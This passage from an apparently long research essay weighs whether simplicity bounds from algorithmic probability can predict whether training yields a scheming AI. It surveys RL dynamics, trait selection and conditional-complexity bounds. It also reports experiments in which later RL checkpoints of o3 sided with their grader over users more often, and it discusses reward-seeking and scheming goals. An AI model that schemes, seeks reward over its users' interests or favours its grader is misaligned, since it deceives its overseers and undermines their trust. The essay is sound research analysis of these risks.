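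The formula also matters for the scheming debate. If two goals lead to identical behaviour in training, D is the same for both, so no amount of data will favour either and only the difference in L remains. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers L for complex solutions, because the weights already contain much of the structure those solutions need. If so, the relevant L depends on what the model has already learned, not on how probable a function is under random weights.

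### Reinforcement learning

The AI systems in the scheming debate are pretrained language models that then undergo long reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Unlike the networks in the experiments above, they start RL with weights far from random and generate much of their own training data.

RL may also change the weights in only a few directions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rank-1 part of the change in each weight matrix, the outer product of two vectors, accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 change has 8,191 free parameters, while the whole matrix has almost 17 million. RL of this kind adjusts an existing model and does not resemble a fresh draw from the prior. But the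 finding concerns gains in reasoning, and a small change in weights could still produce a large change in a model's goals.

Another approach follows particular traits, such as a tendency to seek reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on different RL pipelines and models, and they intend such measurements as a check on the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

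*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from biology to RL. The equation relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, which the paper replaces with reward. In a toy example, reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

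How often a model uses a strategy at the start of RL can therefore determine whether RL ever acts on it. If the model uses the strategy in one out of 2⁴⁰ outputs, a billion sampled outputs have only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Starting frequencies also matter among strategies that do appear. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, and a small calculation illustrates how it can arise. Under the simplest policy-gradient rule, the score of strategy i rises at a rate of

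pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is its current probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose strategies A and B both earn the full reward and begin at 50% and 5%, and a third strategy earns nothing. A's score initially rises ten times as fast as B's. By the time the failing strategy has dropped to 1%, the odds of A over B have grown from 10 to 1 to about 82 to 1, although both earn the same reward. The gap widens by about 3 bits. If B starts a million times rarer than A, the gap widens by a similar amount, so the starting odds still account for most of the final ones.

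Varied training can reverse this. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare but still dominates if the RL environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against diversity.

The simple policy-gradient rule gives a similar boundary. Suppose a general strategy works in all n environments, while each environment also has its own strategy that works only there. Every environment raises the general strategy's score, so the score rises n times as fast as it would with one environment. Training favors the general strategy if n exceeds the starting odds against it. If those odds came from a simplicity prior and the general strategy were 20 bits more complex, 64 environments would be enough at a = 0.3, whereas a = 1 would require about a million. The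 exponent would then still matter, but by setting how many different environments training needs to learn a rare strategy.

Unlike P(f), the starting probabilities in these models measure how often one pretrained model produces a kind of output, which depends on the text it learned from and on any fine-tuning before RL. A complicated strategy that is common in human writing could start out far more frequent than a simple one that people rarely describe. Researchers cannot get these frequencies from an exponent from random networks, but they can measure the more common ones by sampling the model's outputs.

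Experiments on real models have given different results. Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of RL and taught each one that its grader wanted something different from its users or developers. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the starting models, the variety or length of the training, or the details of the replication. A forecast based only on the simplicity of reward-seeking would have predicted the same result for both models.

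## Comparing two goals inside one large model

Carlsmith estimates that two models that differ only in their goals differ by 50 bits or fewer, whereas the complete function of either takes millions or billions of bits to describe. The measurements on small maps compared whole functions, so they do not show whether the bound is useful for comparing two very complex functions that differ this little.

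### Ceilings at a hundred million bits

Suppose two versions of a model, A and B, each compute a function that takes about 10⁸ bits to describe, and B's goal takes 20 bits more than A's. With a = 1 and b = 0, A's ceiling is 2^(−100,000,000), or about 1 in 10^(30 million), and B's is 2^(−100,000,020). Dividing the ceilings gives odds of about a million to 1 in favor of A.

Nobody could check either ceiling. The probabilities are too small to measure by counting. Local-volume estimates can reach them, but changing the cutoff shifts the estimates by millions of orders of magnitude, so a 20-bit difference between two of them would be hard to trust.

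Slack is a separate problem, because functions can lie below their ceilings. Even if the gap were at most 0.001% of K, it could reach 1,000 bits when K is 10⁸ bits. The odds of A over B could then be anything from 2^(−980) to 2^1,020, and the 20-bit difference between the goals only moves the middle of the exponent's range from 0 to 20. The fit on the circadian-clock map was thousands of times looser in proportion, with most of the sampled points 3 to 7 bits from the line for strings of only 50 bits.

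Two upper bounds also don't determine the ratio of the two probabilities, whatever the network's size. In the three-input perceptron, the all-zeros table and the all-ones table both score 3 bits, so they have the same upper bound. The all-zeros table has probability 1/8, but the all-ones table has probability zero, because the weighted sum for the input 000 is always zero and the perceptron then outputs 0. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022), which applies the bound to computer programs that evolve by mutation, states that it is only an upper limit but suggests using it to "predict the prevalence of one output over the other". That works only when both outputs have probabilities near their upper bounds, which may not be true of two goals that someone has picked.

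### A bound on changes

Most of the 1,000 bits of slack would probably come from what A and B have in common. For instance, if long multiplication is hard to implement in this kind of network, both versions become rarer by the same factor, which cancels. Only slack specific to one goal affects the odds.

A bound on the step from one function to a similar one would isolate that part. Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, derived one for biology. They start with a shape x, choose a random genetic sequence that produces it, and make one random mutation. The probability that the new sequence produces the shape y is P(x→y), and

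P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−K(y|x,f) + O(1))

where f is the map from sequences to shapes.

The proof follows the unconditional one, except that the short program is given x and f and lists only the sequences that produce x. It then makes every single mutation and counts how often each shape results. A common shape gets a short codeword, so its description given x and f must also be short. If f has a short description, K(y|x) can replace K(y|x,f). A likely result of a mutation must therefore be either simple or similar to the starting shape.

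Dingle and colleagues estimate K(y|x) as the compressed length of x and y together minus the compressed length of x alone. They rescale this estimate using the number of shapes that one mutation can reach, and predict a = 1 and b = 0.

This estimate would be useless for the 10⁸-bit functions, because an error of 0.001% in either compressed length would be 1,000 bits. It is already unreliable for small differences in small systems. In the RNA test below, several shapes differed slightly from the starting shape but had an estimated conditional complexity of zero, and some of them were rare. Dingle and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the measure and the O(1) terms they ignored.

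### Tests on biological forms

For the RNA test, they took the shape of one random 40-letter sequence, generated many other sequences that fold into the same shape, and mutated each once. The fitted upper bound had a = 1.1 and b = 0, very close to the prediction. Unconditional complexity predicted the probabilities poorly, so knowing the starting shape mattered. They also guessed that the conditionally simpler of two shapes would be more probable, and were right for 86% of pairs produced by random mutations and 79% of pairs drawn uniformly from the list of shapes.

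The other test used a machine-learning program to predict the local structure of a stretch of 20 amino acids from an antibody against a SARS coronavirus. The fit was a = 1.6 and b = −2, and the guesses were right 79% and 77% of the time.

Both maps are fairly direct, so Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tried harder ones. They asked whether the probability falls as conditional complexity rises, whether the upper edge of the points is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and whether that line has the predicted slope. Each percentage in the table is a share of the starting shapes that passed the previous test:

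| Map | Possible inputs | Possible outputs | Probability falls | Straight upper edge | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circadian clock | about 10¹³ | about 530,000 | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| Random 15 × 15 matrix | about 32,000 | about 32,000 | 88% | 54% | 68% |
| Seal teeth, by number of cusps | continuous | continuous | 92% | 100% | 91% |
| Seal teeth, by surface detail | continuous | continuous | 92% | 83% | 67% |
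| Self-assembling tiles | about 17 million | 22 | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| Simplified proteins, 25 units | about 33 million | about 100,000 | 49% | 47% | 94% |

These figures slightly overstate the theory's success. If every input counts equally instead of every starting shape, the slope prediction succeeds for only 14% of the clock's cases. The paper's text also gives lower success rates for the tooth slopes, 57% and 34%. For the simplified proteins, the points fall into two clusters with nothing between them, and Dingle and colleagues consider the evidence weak regardless of the statistics. They conclude that few cases pass all three tests.

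The random matrix is the most relevant of these maps to large models. Its description is too long to allow a general preference for simple outputs, but single mutations still weakly favoured outputs with low conditional complexity (average rank correlation −0.21). Dingle and colleagues suggest that the matrix is complex but far from arbitrary. By their count, its 225 entries hold about 360 bits, whereas a completely random assignment of outputs to inputs would take about 490,000. Similar inputs therefore still tend to give similar outputs.

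### What a network would have to supply

In a network, a setting of the weights corresponds to a sequence, and a change in the weights corresponds to a mutation. If x is the model's present function and y is that function with a goal added, K(y|x) is roughly the length of the goal's description. The 10⁸ bits drop out, along with the slack from everything x and y share.

This requires the change to leave the rest of the function unaltered, but changes to real models often affect it too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models and scored 500 of the altered copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The changes that most improved one task tended to harm others, and the copies' rankings on different tasks agreed less in larger models. If adopting goal A also alters 1,000 unrelated answers, and each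 alteration takes one bit to describe, the description of the change grows by 1,000 bits, and the difference between the goals is again small by comparison.

We can't avoid this by ignoring the side effects and asking only which goal the new model has, because the output is then a label with a handful of possible values, and the bound needs many possible outputs. Dingle and colleagues explicitly exclude maps with so few outputs, such as one that gives whether a patient has cancer. Whether a model is a schemer is the same kind of output. The tiles, which have only 22 outputs, also did worst in the later tests.

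The distribution of steps must also have a short description. Uniformly random mutations and random noise of a fixed size meet this requirement, but training steps don't, because they depend on the data and the rewards. The proof still works if the data and rewards count as given, but the complexity in the exponent is then conditional on them too. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that a yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit for each answer the model produces. Their RL runs used 7,500 maths problems and sampled four answers per problem in each of three passes, which allows up to 90,000 bits of reward. That is enough to outweigh a 20-bit handicap if the rewards favour one goal even slightly. The difference in conditional complexity decides between the goals only when the rewards do not distinguish them, though that is the situation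 that worries people about schemers.

The number of steps also matters. Dingle and colleagues warn that after many mutations a sequence is effectively a new random draw, so the unconditional bound applies again. A long RL run has thousands of steps, but their combined effect on the weights may still be small.

### Starting from pretrained weights

Post-training turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pretrained weights take a very long description and are part of the map from weight changes to behaviour, so this map, like the random matrix, does not have limited complexity. For example, a small weight change can make a pretrained model answer questions in fluent French. Describing that behaviour from scratch would take an enormous description, but it is easy to reach because the pretrained weights already encode French.

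Given the weights, however, the change may be small. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. Adjusting only 200 parameters reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. If such a small slice through the space of possible weights contains a good solution, the good solutions probably extend widely in most other directions and should occupy a comparatively large volume.

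Morris and colleagues went much further, using reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, each of which scales a fixed random pattern built from the model's own weight matrices. This raised a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Larger models needed smaller updates. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, reached only 83% with 13 numbers. They suggest that imitation forces a model to absorb irrelevant details of the answers as well as the method.

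Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the quantity more directly. They define the complexity of a task given a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it can use the model's weights for free. They searched for short programs containing compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small weight updates:

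| Starting model | Result | Description of the change (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90% of full fine-tuning on one task | 3,200, at 16 bits per parameter |
| Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion parameters | 91% on GSM8K | 208 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion, pretrained only | 72% on GSM8K | 4,358 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion, pretrained only | its best score on GSM8K, 68% | about 5 million |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion, pretrained only | its best score on GSM8K, 58% | about 50 billion |

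All of these are upper limits, since a shorter description may exist. Some also leave out the code that applies the change. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included both tasks they compared.

The smallest updates are therefore about as long as the 110-bit RNA strings and 128-bit truth tables of the small experiments, which seems to bring the problem back into the range that people have measured. Counting also becomes feasible again, because a change that takes 10 bits to specify should occur about once in a thousand random steps.

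Gan and Isola did such a count by adding normally distributed noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 altered copies of each model and recorded the share that beat the original by a given margin. The share rose steadily with model size. For larger models, picking the 50 best random copies and combining their answers by vote mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on the same budget. Small models are in what Gan and Isola call a "needle in a haystack" regime, where a random change almost never helps.

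This is the closest anyone has come to measuring P(x→y) for a language model, but it may not be measuring new functions. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights untouched and added a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this worked as well as changing all the weights, or better. They attribute the gains to variety in the outputs followed by selection and voting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some evidence that volume matters. It compared 72 combinations of model and behaviour. Random steps produced an improved copy in 17% of the quarter with the widest regions of suitable weights, and in none of the quarter with the narrowest. Width and success were moderately correlated, at 0.43.

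None of this shows that changes with short descriptions are the likely ones. Gan and Isola's experiment on a small network suggests that the pretraining data determine which changes are likely. They trained the network to continue curves such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, then added random noise to its weights. The altered copies continued a test curve in many ways that resembled the training curves. Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the output. After pretraining on straight lines only, nearly all the copies continued the curve as a straight line.

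The better reading is that the pretrained model serves as the reference machine, the language in which description length is measured. A ten-token sentence that the model predicts at 3 bits per token has a description length of 30 bits, while a ten-token sentence on a subject absent from its training data has a much longer one. These lengths are back within the measured range, but exponents from random networks don't apply to them, because those exponents are based on a different measure of complexity. Ranking two goals would require their description lengths given one particular set of weights, and another pretrained model could reverse the order.

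This brings back the worry that "simple" will come to mean "likely". It doesn't have to, because K(y|θ), the length of the shortest program for y on an ordinary computer that can read the weights θ, does not depend on how training moves the weights. But practical estimates of K(y|θ) use the model itself to compress the prompts and data, so an independent check would have to compare those estimates with counts of random steps.

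### Using an exponent of 1 anyway

Someone who needs an answer could still argue for a ≈ 1. When complexity is measured in true bits, theory gives that value at every size, including for the conditional bound. The lower exponents measured on small maps mostly reflect complexity estimates that are inflated relative to true bits, and the RNA fit of 1.1 is consistent with a ≈ 1. The constant b and any slack shared by the two goals cancel when the goals are compared. Ignoring simplicity amounts to setting a = 0, but networks with a near 0 generalise badly, so nobody uses them.

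The argument fits the version of the case for scheming that Carlsmith considers strongest. Some goals will be easier to build than others even when they are all made from concepts already in the world model, and because so many goals could lead to scheming, the easiest goal is plausibly one of them.

How much the remaining slack matters depends on how widely it varies between goals. Suppose that the difference between the two goals' slacks follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and that A is 20 bits simpler than B. The chance that A is really the more probable is then:

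| Typical difference in slack (standard deviation, bits) | Chance that the simpler goal is more probable |
|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 51% |

Simplicity is a good guide to which of the two goals is more likely when the variation is a few bits, as on the small maps, but it is hardly better than chance when the variation is 1,000 bits.

Centring the distribution on zero probably favours the simpler goal too much. In the RNA test, the measured ratios between probabilities were smaller than predicted, although they correlated strongly with the differences in complexity. Dingle and colleagues explain that very simple shapes can fall far below the bound, while complex ones have less room to do so. The protein fit erred in the other direction. For a complexity difference of 20 bits, an exponent of 1.6 instead of 1 multiplies the odds by 2¹², or about 4,000,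 so knowing that a map follows the bound fairly well is not enough to determine the odds.

### Giving no number

The first objection to giving any number is that the 20 bits come from comparing only the goals, which critics of counting arguments say is a mistake. One critic imagined an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. There are countless possible llamas, but each such network has to use weights to draw and delete one, so these networks take up less of parameter space than networks that leave those weights free. On this view, a schemer has to use weights to hold a goal and to infer from that goal that it should do well in training. If this fixed 100 weights to 8 bits each, it would take 800 bits, forty times the supposed saving.

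Defenders reply that the machinery isn't extra, because any model that does well has to work out what its trainers want.

The dispute is partly about what to count. Program length ignores running time, so working something out at run time adds nothing to it, whereas a count of constrained weights includes every circuit that does the working out. The schemer may be 20 bits simpler by the first measure and hundreds of bits more complex by the second. The exponent only multiplies this difference, so estimating it can't resolve a disagreement about the difference's sign.

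A weaker argument needs no exponent. Carlsmith gives most weight to this "hazy" counting argument. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to expect otherwise. Belrose and Pope object that it still spreads probability roughly evenly over kinds of goals, and that nothing justifies this. Defenders answer that serious versions of the argument never relied on an even spread and concern the complexity of goals relative to a fixed world model. But they concede that these versions assume a separate slot for the goal and guess at how the world model represents things. A difference of exactly 20 bits is meaningful only under those assumptions, so anyone who doubts them has no ΔK to put into the formula.

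The objection from slack weakens as the difference grows. If slack varies between goals with a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, the 10,000-bit gap that Hubinger also considered is ten standard deviations, and the simpler goal would almost certainly be more probable under the prior. Carlsmith's estimate is much smaller because he assumes that a goal can reuse the model's concepts while adding almost no complexity.
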